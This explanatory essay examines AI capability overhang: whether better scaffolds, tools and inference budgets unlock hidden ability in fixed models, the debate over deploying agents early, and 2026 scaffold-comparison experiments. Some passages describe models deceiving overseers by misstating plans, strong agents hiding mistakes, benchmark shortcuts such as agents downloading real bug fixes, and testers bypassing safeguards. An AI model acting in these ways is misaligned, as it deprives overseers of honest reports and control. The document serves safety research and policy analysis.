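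Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of computer security to argue for resilience. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, since early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers brought down major websites. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

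However, resilience depends on the same slow institutions. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also take years to replace vulnerable computers, while an attacker can copy a scaffold in an afternoon. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise much of this problem, saying that resilience needs action from many more people than nonproliferation does and that the US federal government is not known for doing that kind of coordination well. The slower institutions are to adopt anything, the greater the attackers' advantage, so slow adoption could make misuse worse.

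### Where the two arguments conflict

If the model sets the limit, the effects of AI should rise sharply when a better model comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those effects to come slowly even if models improve rapidly. Some readers found this view more convincing after a disappointing GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they might have misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either.

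OpenClaw makes it difficult to hold both that the model sets the limit and that adoption is slow. If people took it up so quickly mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5, then a better model removed a barrier to adoption, and adoption had been slow partly because models were weak. If adoption is slow however good the models are, each release adds abilities that few people use. The usage gap then grows, and a better product or a determined attacker could suddenly put those unused abilities to use.

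The two arguments can both be right about different harms. One way to tell which applies is to ask what would have to change for the harm to occur:

| Possible harm | Would it need a better model? | Would it need institutions to adopt AI? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent designs a pathogen that no existing model can design, even with the best tools | Yes | No |
| Hospitals across a country rely on the same faulty diagnostic agent | No | Yes |
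| A careless employee lets an agent delete a customer database | No | No |
| A criminal uses an agent to run a fraud that existing models can already manage | No | No |

Neither argument gives much reassurance about the last two rows. The model is already good enough, and one person can decide to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. They hold that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that society should focus its efforts there. In 2025 they noted that the spread of AI companions and some of the harm done by flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, while widely predicted harms such as AI-driven election manipulation had not occurred. They called the social effects of AI over the following three to five years "anyone's guess", even if people only made wider use of the abilities that models already had.

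## The argument for deploying agents early

Some people accept that existing models have untapped abilities and conclude that developers should draw them out sooner, because an agent built on a weak model can do only limited damage and people can learn from its mistakes. On this view, if developers wait until models are strong before building agents, the same mistakes will come all at once and do far more damage.

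Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this case in *On AutoGPT* in April 2023, when AutoGPT had just become the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. He wanted to avoid an "agent overhang". His Plan A would have been to keep AI systems from becoming agents at all, because a model that only answers questions doesn't pursue goals of its own, and people could use its answers to work out how to build agents safely. But anyone can turn a model into an agent by wrapping code around it. People were already doing so as fast as they could, including someone who made ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity.

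Plan B was to turn current models into agents straight away. Society would then face more capable agents gradually and get "fire alarms", or warnings early enough for people to correct course. Mowshowitz thought this had little downside, because AutoGPT had achieved almost nothing. It strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left jobs half finished.

He also wanted researchers to run deliberate experiments, such as putting an agent in an online game, telling it to collect as much gold as possible and seeing whether it took over the game. He warned that a strong enough agent might not stay inside the game, since it could talk to the human players. He also asked sceptics to say in advance what would worry them, because otherwise people can explain away each warning as it comes. He suggested one possible threshold, an agent that makes money on its own after paying its costs.

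Plan B assumes that people will build agents regardless of what anyone else does. If so, one more company building them early changes little, and the argument mainly supports testing agents that are about to exist anyway. Testing something like ChaosGPT in a controlled setting a month before hobbyists build it is clearly useful, but building a much better version that nobody else would have attempted is harder to justify.

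### Losing time now to gain time later

AI safety researchers debated a more cautious version of the argument in 2023. Its supporters mainly wanted to publish what agents could and couldn't do, and only tentatively favoured speeding up agent development. They worried that companies were investing billions of dollars in bigger models and perhaps only millions in agents, and that once the rewards grew, companies would invest heavily in agents and make the easy improvements all at once. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later.

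The trade is easier to see with a formula. Suppose work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now but slows it by *g* days later, because the easy improvements have gone. If a later day is worth *v* times as much for safety as a day now, the net gain, measured in present days, is

*g* × *v* − 1.

Supporters guessed that *g* was about 0.5, though they considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. They put *v* at about 2 for technical work, because researchers could study more realistic failures once AI was powerful. That gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. They thought governments would respond even more strongly to powerful AI, and with *v* at 3 the trade gains half a day. With *g* at 0.2 and *v* at 2, it loses 0.6 days. Nobody has measured *g* or *v*, and small changes in them reverse the answer.

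The value of *g* also depends on how neglected agents are. Speeding up every part of AI by a day gives back no time, since it brings everything a day closer. Agents looked like an exception in 2023 because so few people were working on them. OpenAI and Anthropic now both sell programming agents and improve them constantly, so agents are less neglected.

The case for publishing test results is stronger than the case for building better agents. Engineers at AI companies already have a good sense of what their models can do, so governments and the public learn the most from published results. Supporters guessed that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any acceleration it caused.

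They also thought that deploying agents early should go together with slower training, a conclusion companies rarely advertise. In their view, if existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffold, the most important response would be to notice this and slow the training of models beyond GPT-4. People could then get the benefits from relatively safe models they already had.

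### Are agents safer when people can read their plans?

A related claim is that scaffolds are a relatively safe way to make agents. A model might pursue goals because it imitates people in its training text, or because training rewarded it for succeeding at long tasks. A scaffold can instead state a goal in words, prompt the model for a plan and carry out the steps. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, prefers the scaffold because developers can read the plan and rewrite the goal. They still can't read the calculations that produce each sentence, but he expects those calculations to be much less agent-like than the whole system.

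Supporters of early agents added that a good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. They thought a weaker model was less likely to deceive the people training it.

Cotton-Barratt noted that a model that has learned through training to pursue goals may have reason to misstate its plans, which would make the readable text misleading. He therefore proposed that developers use fine-tuning to make individual answers helpful and truthful, but avoid training whole agents to get results in the outside world.

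Critics replied in 2023 that companies wouldn't build agents whose steps people could read. They said AutoGPT didn't really work, and they knew of hardly any task where splitting the job into readable steps beat a well-written prompt. They predicted that companies would instead train models on whole tasks in complicated simulated environments, and that planning would move inside the network, where it would be hard to inspect. Supporters answered that models did best when they reasoned in words and used tools designed for people, and they expected training on whole tasks to add little.

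Developers have since done much of what the critics predicted, by training models with reinforcement learning on whole sequences of actions. A 2025 survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describes this move away from prompts containing a few worked examples. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the training to web search, software engineering and online shopping. Another survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), says the main challenge now includes teaching models when to act and how to recover from failures.

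Training can even teach a model to work without its external tools. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) starts with a model that uses tools to examine images, then gradually replaces their real output during training with the model's own simulation of it, until the model can work without the tools. A log of tool calls would then be empty, although the model might still write out its simulated results.

The supporters were also partly right. Agents such as Codex still write out requests to use tools, so a person can check which commands they ran. But a record of an agent's actions is less informative than a record of its reasons. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse as AI improves. The readability of scaffolds is therefore a much weaker reason to deploy agents early than it seemed in 2023. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend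 on readability, since people can learn from an accident without having read the agent's plan.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes early deployment company policy. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden step. In that case, weak systems would offer little useful practice, which the company says is why it treated its GPT-2 model so cautiously in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It calls this approach "iterative deployment".

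Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history and has complained that the company was rewriting it "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* explains that Brundage thinks the gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can learn from use while being cautious about who gets access.

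The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, raises a more basic objection. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) argues that OpenAI's plan for preventing this relies on unproven assumptions, and that the company should have to prove them. One such assumption would be that weak and strong systems fail in similar ways. If a strong agent can hide its mistakes and a weak one can't, experience with the weak one may only make people overconfident.

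OpenAI concedes some of this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model became too dangerous for general release, the company might limit it to trusted users or release only things the AI had made. OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged that the balance of benefits and harms could shift enough to significantly change the company's plans for continuous deployment.

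Gradual release also goes further than Plan B. Mowshowitz wanted people to turn the models they already had into agents, whereas OpenAI's policy also covers releasing new models. Someone could accept Plan B and still want the next model delayed.

In January 2026, OpenAI made a separate case for closing the usage gap. It promised very rapid economic growth, affordable healthcare and faster science if people made fuller use of AI, and proposed to help by publishing economic data and widening access to its tools. Osborne warned that countries slow to adopt AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. He offered governments help through OpenAI's programmes, including one for schools and universities whose first partners included Estonia and Greece. OpenAI and Osborne both made economic arguments, and neither claimed that wider use now would prevent a dangerous jump later.

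OpenAI earns more when people use its tools more, so it has a commercial reason to find the safety case for wide release convincing. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), its finance chief named closing the gap as the company's priority for the year. The safety case may still be right, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

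### Does each release pay for the next model?

Deploying agents early is meant to give people more time to adapt, but if the revenue from agents speeds up development, people will have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives. Friar describes a cycle in which adoption brings revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power produces stronger models that more people adopt. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts.

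Supporters of deploying agents early accept that this is a real drawback, but argue that early spending makes later growth harder. Once companies have bought all the available chips, further growth has to wait for manufacturers to make more, and then for new factories. Supporters also think the most enthusiastic investors are already spending so much that further excitement adds little.

Friar's figures are inconclusive. Revenue and computing power grew together, but she believes a shortage of computing power held revenue back, so revenue growth may partly result from growth in computing power. She also calls agents "the next phase" of the business, which suggests they accounted for only part of the earlier growth. Still, the effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. In the break-even case above, if extra investment cancelled a fifth of the time gained later, *g* would fall from 0.5 to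 0.4 and the trade would lose 0.2 days for every day of acceleration.

### Have other technologies jumped after a delay?

The case for hurrying also assumes that a delay would lead to a jump. Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical examples in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He was interested in hardware overhang, in which AI might leap forward after, say, a five-year government ban on AI progress because chips had kept improving. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, looking for a steady trend that an outside event had interrupted, followed by a rapid return to the trend.

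The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once people put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again.

Other cases fitted less well. Optical cables improved rapidly after a pause, but the pause was technical, because the next design needed three changes to work at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

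Heninger suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields while it lasts, and the workers are slow to return. Suppliers may also improve an input more slowly when they lose a major customer, as chipmakers would if AI companies stopped buying chips.

A reader proposed a counterexample in the online discussion of the study. A treaty limited warship building between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and by the reader's count, the US Navy's aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found that the data on naval tonnage seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation and how much a country spends. The reader still expected a jump in AI after a pause, but agreed that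 the pause would slow progress overall.

Heninger's result applies only partly to agents, because the technology that lags is the scaffold, while its input, the model, keeps improving. If developers had neglected agents, there would have been no ban to lift, and companies would have kept improving models to sell as chatbots. Two of his explanations for the lack of jumps would therefore be weaker. The land speed record is a closer parallel, since aircraft makers kept improving jet engines regardless of what happened in car racing.

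But Heninger also points out that few people had much at stake in the land speed record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car sooner. Agents are very valuable commercially, so people have a strong incentive to try a new model in a scaffold as soon as it comes out. This makes a large overhang less likely to build up through neglect and reduces the need to release agents early to prevent one. Abilities with no commercial use, such as help with biological weapons, are an exception, but releasing agents early wouldn't reveal much about those either.

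### Do small incidents lead to lasting defences?

If early deployment works as its supporters expect, small incidents should lead to defences that still work when models improve. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. If the company just restores a backup and carries on, people learn very little from the incident. But if agent makers respond by requiring confirmation before any irreversible deletion, and keep that rule when they switch to stronger models, later agents will be somewhat safer. Even then, the improvement counts in favour of early deployment only if ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

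In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures its tests had missed, which led the company to pause access and add new tests and monitoring. This is good evidence that developers can learn things from use that they don't learn from testing. However, this was a small trial under close supervision, more like the staged release of GPT-2 than a campaign to get whole countries using agents.

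Safeguards can also improve without an accident to prompt it. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time its testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. An improvement that comes with a new model may not help people still running the old one.

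Evidence from outside the companies would be more convincing, particularly if it showed a fix spreading to firms that hadn't had the original incident. Evidence that the same failures recurred in agents whose makers already knew about them would count against early deployment.

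## How much better tools improve a fixed model

Researchers can find out how much untapped ability a model has by keeping its weights fixed, changing the scaffold and measuring how much the results change. Most of the careful experiments date from 2026 and test programming. Several showed no improvement, but in one widely noticed comparison a different scaffold nearly doubled a model's score.

### Converting a gain into training compute

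Suppose a new tool adds 10 points to a model's maths score and a new prompt adds 5 points to its reading score. Those numbers don't show which change helped more. Davidson and colleagues therefore express each improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. If a developer trained a model with compute *C*, and would have needed compute *C′* to reach the improved score without the tool, then

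compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

A gain of 5 means the model performs as well with the tool as a model trained with five times the compute performs without it. The definition assumes the developer spends the compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

Turning this into time requires an estimate of how fast developers increase training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 5 times a year for frontier language models. The conversion is

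months = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly growth),

so a gain of 5 is worth 12 × log 5 / log 5 = 12 months. A gain of 20 is worth about 22 months rather than four years, because the growth compounds. Epoch AI also gives a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6 times a year, which would make a gain of 5 worth between 11 and 14 months.

These figures probably overstate how much a tool helps. Developers also find more efficient ways to train, so models improve faster than growth in compute alone would suggest. If training efficiency tripled every year (an invented figure) while compute grew fivefold, the combined growth would be 15-fold a year, and a tool that helped as much as 5 times more training compute would equal only about 7 months of progress. Extra training compute also tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator improves it only at arithmetic.

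### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, even though fine-tuning for them costs little. They based their estimates on published cases in which a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than twentyfold.

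The review contains little evidence about scaffolds. It covers three scaffolding techniques but had enough data to estimate a gain for only one, an agent called LATS. LATS produced a gain of more than 10 on short programming exercises and cost about 80 times as much to run. The largest gain came from fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. This gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions but zero on many other language tests, which is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measure of general ability.

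In METR's March 2024 study, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 helped much more than METR's scaffolds did. The raw pretrained model, in a basic scaffold, completed about 5 per cent of 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30 per cent, an increase of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR's engineers then added better tools and had a second model, trained on human ratings, choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose by another 8 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

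The two results are closer than they look, because the kind of training that produced METR's 26 points also produced the largest gain among the enhancements Davidson and colleagues list. But AI companies now do this training themselves, mostly before release, so outsiders can't gain much by repeating it. The same probably applies to prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, which were worth more than 9 in 2023.

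### Swapping the scaffold in 2026

An agent's results usually vary between identical runs, so a scaffold that solves three more tasks than another may have done so by chance. To account for this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same combinations of model and scaffold without changes. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's hidden tests. They tested seven models in Claude Code, in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line.

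A rerun changed the outcome of 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks at the median, the same share as switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26 per cent. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 447 tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the engineering in Claude Code made no detectable difference to how many bugs these models could fix.

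Liu and Han did find a few real differences between scaffolds. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own scaffolds were making models look weaker than they were. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about as often as it lost, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent.

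Some of the failures suggest why. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. On one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified the result as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. These scaffolds are designed for a person to check in now and then, but nobody does so in METR's tests. METR's result is therefore good evidence about agents working alone, but weaker evidence about agents supervised by a programmer or an attacker.

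A comparison of current products would miss any gains that built up over several years of scaffold development. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent from Alibaba, with one unchanged model. They ran 50 tasks twice on each release. The success rate varied between 23 and 39 per cent with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. The average number of tokens per task rose by over 70 per cent between the first releases and the last.

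The experiment stopped every run after ten minutes, which may have penalised later releases for taking more steps. But Liu and Han found a similar result without such a tight limit. When they ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, its score was within one task of its score in the current release.

Richer scaffolds can also make agents worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions*, or *BOBA* (2026), compares four models in mini-SWE-agent and in three more elaborate scaffolds. None of the twelve pairings with a more elaborate scaffold did better than the same model in mini-SWE-agent, and five did clearly worse, including one that scored 29 points lower.

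In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) used public leaderboard results to estimate how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear in only one scaffold, so the two effects can't be separated. Bulut therefore used only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlap. In those runs, the model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation, the scaffold for 14 per cent and the particular pairing for 5 per cent. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding shares were 88, 8 and 4 per cent.

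Such shares depend on which models are in the sample. The SWE-bench leaderboard covers three years of submissions, so differences between scaffolds will look small next to the improvement in models over that time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing three recent, closely matched open-weight models in three scaffolds. The scaffold still mattered much less than the model. It explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the model explained 2.7 per cent and the task itself 32 per cent.

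### The same success rate at a different price

Scaffolds change how much an agent costs to run. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was close to statistically significant. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. With 100 million tokens and the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose would solve about 3,550 such tasks and OpenCode 87.

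Cost matters to anyone running thousands of agents, including a criminal, but the scaffolds probably differ in cost by much less than fortyfold. Agents resend their whole history at every step, and model providers charge much less for text they have just processed (between 3 and 29 per cent of the normal price for two models that Liu and Han tested). The scaffolds may also count tokens differently. When Liu and Han priced each run at the providers' actual rates, the most expensive scaffold cost up to 3 or 4 times as much as the cheapest for one model, and less than 10 per cent more for others.

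Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report a larger saving in *Just a Wrapper?*, based on a public leaderboard of 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one made for the benchmark let a model reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They equate this saving with roughly two years of progress, because they estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. These years of falling prices are a different measure from the months of training growth calculated above. A hundredfold saving lets someone run many more copies of a model, but it doesn't mean any copy can do something new.

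### Why some experiments find large gains

The gain from a better scaffold depends heavily on the scaffold it is compared with. One example comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In December 2025 its makers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78 per cent in Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, who submitted the Claude Code scaffold, also found that the automatic grader was rejecting correct answers. The makers checked these cases by hand, and their corrections raised the Claude Code score to 95 per cent.

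*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then corrected 15 faulty tasks in the benchmark and another 20 that agents could pass by taking a shortcut. On the new version, Opus 4.5 scored 82 per cent in CORE-Agent and 90 per cent in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. Even that difference may overstate Claude Code's advantage, because the model's extended reasoning was on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent. The near-doubling is therefore poor evidence of hidden ability in Opus 4.5.

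The GPT-5.4 result is harder to dismiss. On the repaired benchmark, the model scored 51 per cent in CORE-Agent and 95 per cent in OpenAI's Codex at the same reasoning setting. In OpenCode, which OpenAI didn't make, it scored 85 per cent at a higher reasoning setting. So most of the gap probably arose because CORE-Agent suited the model badly, and any of several ordinary scaffolds would probably have closed most of it. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated it, which is what critics of safety thresholds worry about.

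A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can produce even larger gaps. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19 per cent when researchers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter, and 73 per cent with a full one. Tools can also give agents the answers. Agents had web access in Liu and Han's early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real bug fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

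*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between scaffolds in a planned comparison. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in the ReAct scaffold and 84 per cent in one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions varied by only 6 points across scaffolds.

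However, the ReAct version had different tools, including a web browser in place of the other scaffolds' search tool. Starace's third scaffold, which writes a plan and then carries it out, had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater one and helped Opus by a similar amount, so the tools, rather than the division of labour, could plausibly explain much of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a separate planning step may help more when the model can't reason at length by itself.

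Most of the specialised scaffolds in Gundlach and colleagues' data beat the general-purpose scaffold on accuracy, but people had built many of them for the benchmarks on which they did well, and they might do worse elsewhere. A company with one valuable task might still gain a lot from a specialised scaffold, since it doesn't need the tool to work on anything else. Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did, the reverse of Bulut's result. They stress that their comparisons depend on the one scaffold they used as a baseline, which makes the model write Python code for every action.

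Some models may depend on a particular scaffold because their developers trained them in it. CORE-Bench's creators suspected this of the Claude 4.5 models. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. But their own tests found no sign of this dependence in Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

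If companies do train models and scaffolds together, outsiders have less to discover, because the companies have already found combinations that work well. A copied scaffold is also less useful with a different model. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the theft or leak of a scaffold, such as the accidental leak of Claude Code's code in March 2026, matters more if the scaffold works well with any model.

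Nearly all the experiments that found no gain tested programming, where companies train models hardest. METR warned in 2024 that dangerous abilities might be further from the tasks OpenAI had trained for, and so leave more room for easy improvements. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade body's summary of AISI's findings, reports that better scaffolding consistently improved models' results on hacking tests. But Liu and Han also tried one DeepSeek model on spreadsheet editing, and no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points. The null results support the model-limit argument when the task is fixing bugs, but they don't show how much a scaffold could improve an agent's hacking or laboratory planning.

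### Do stronger models gain less?

In programming, the benefit of an elaborate scaffold seems to shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 34 to 54 per cent depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored only from 73 to 78 per cent. The range may be narrower partly because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve.

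*Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that very weak models couldn't use a complex scaffold reliably, models in the middle gained the most, and strong models solved many tasks without help. If that holds more widely, the capability overhang would be largest in mid-level models, which include many that people can download and modify. That would support Goemans and colleagues' worry about how many people can reach a dangerous level of capability more than it would support the fear that somebody will push the best models far beyond what their developers have seen.

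Starace predicted that more capable models would gain less from better tools, but on the harder GAIA questions Opus 4.7 gained at least as much as Anthropic's smaller models. This result fits Goemans and colleagues' expectation that complex systems get more out of a strong model, but the mismatch in tools makes it hard to know how much weight to give the result.

Some parts of a scaffold seem to matter more than others. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system by Lin and colleagues that starts with a bare command line and automatically revises its own scaffold using feedback from earlier runs. Adding long-term memory raised the success rate by 5.6 points and adding tools raised it by 3.3, but the new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. The finished scaffold also worked with models from four families. The system is a modest version of the hypothetical self-improving scaffold in *The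 Agency Overhang* (2023). It reached 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while the minimal mini-SWE-agent has reached about 74 per cent with a frontier model.

### Spending more on inference

Giving an agent more time and more attempts is a different kind of improvement from giving it a better scaffold, and the evidence for it is stronger. In the AISI tests described earlier, a twentyfold increase in the token limit lengthened the strongest models' time horizon on hacking tasks about sevenfold. If the improvement was steady across that range, the horizon grew as

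(token limit)^0.65,

so each doubling of the limit lengthened the horizon by about 57 per cent. Returns were diminishing but still large, and nobody had changed the weights.

Success rates on hacking tasks rose substantially for older models as well as newer ones when UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave them unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. AISI needed a compaction tool to get this result, so a scaffold that adds nothing on short tasks can still be essential for using a large budget.

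Extra tokens don't always help. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the agent's time horizon barely changed. METR's tasks differ from AISI's, and its smaller budget was already three times AISI's starting limit of 2.5 million, so the agent may have stopped benefiting from extra tokens by 8 million. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 92 per cent on its lowest tested reasoning setting and 97 per cent on its highest, which leaves too little room to measure any further gain.

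Heavy token use doesn't show that an agent is making progress, either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones, probably because agents kept editing and retesting the same faulty fix. A larger budget helps mainly when something can check the attempts, as in AISI's hacking tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 for the maths technique described earlier, in which a second program picks the best of a hundred candidate solutions. That equals about two years of growth in training compute at the current rate.

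Such spending becomes easier as computing gets cheaper, but only slowly for a fixed model. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would take more than seven years to make a twentyfold increase in token use affordable on today's budget. Better software for running models could shorten this considerably. Even so, an attacker who wants to use many more tokens next year will mostly have to spend more money.

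### An old model with new tools

The most direct way to test for a capability overhang is to give an old model the best tools available today and compare it with a new model in a plain scaffold. If the old model does better, tools can substitute for at least one generation of training. If it does much worse, most of the improvement required the new model.

Nobody in these studies set out to run exactly this test, but several published results contain versions of it. Davidson and colleagues' method is a close relative, since it looks for small models with enhancements that beat large models without them. More recent results allow comparisons between successive models from the same company:

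| Test and source | Older model, richer scaffold | Newer model, plainer scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original CORE-Bench (*CORE-Bench is solved*) | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code: 47% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CORE-Agent: 44% |
| Repaired CORE-Bench (Nadgir and colleagues) | GPT-5 in Codex: 85% | GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent: 51% |
| Repaired CORE-Bench (Nadgir and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code: 90% | Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent: 100% |
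| SWE-bench Verified (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in PatchPilot: 54% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent: 53% |
| 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks (Liu and Han) | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code: 35 or 36 solved | Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent: 37 solved |
| 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks (Liu and Han) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code: 21 and 23 solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent: 21 and 20 solved |

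Four of the six comparisons are close to a tie. GPT-5 wins easily, but only because GPT-5.4 did so badly in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 got everything right in the same scaffold, even with its reasoning turned off. The table suggests that a good scaffold can sometimes make up for a small step between models. A tie can also mean that neither the new model nor the scaffold added much, as seems likely for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

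Better scaffolds did not close the gap between models that were further apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score in any listed scaffold was 54 per cent, which matches the next model in a plain scaffold but is 23 points below the 77 per cent that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in that same plain scaffold. The scaffolds listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from that model's own era, however, so this isn't quite a test of an old model with today's tools.

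A better test would run a model at least two years old and a current model, each in both a plain scaffold and the best available one, and repeat every run. Both models would need the same token budget and enough engineering effort to fix obvious mismatches with the scaffold. The tasks should include some that companies have had little reason to train for, such as the harder parts of a network intrusion. If the old model caught up with the current one on those tasks but still did worse at fixing bugs, the overhang would be concentrated in the abilities that safety testers most need to know about.

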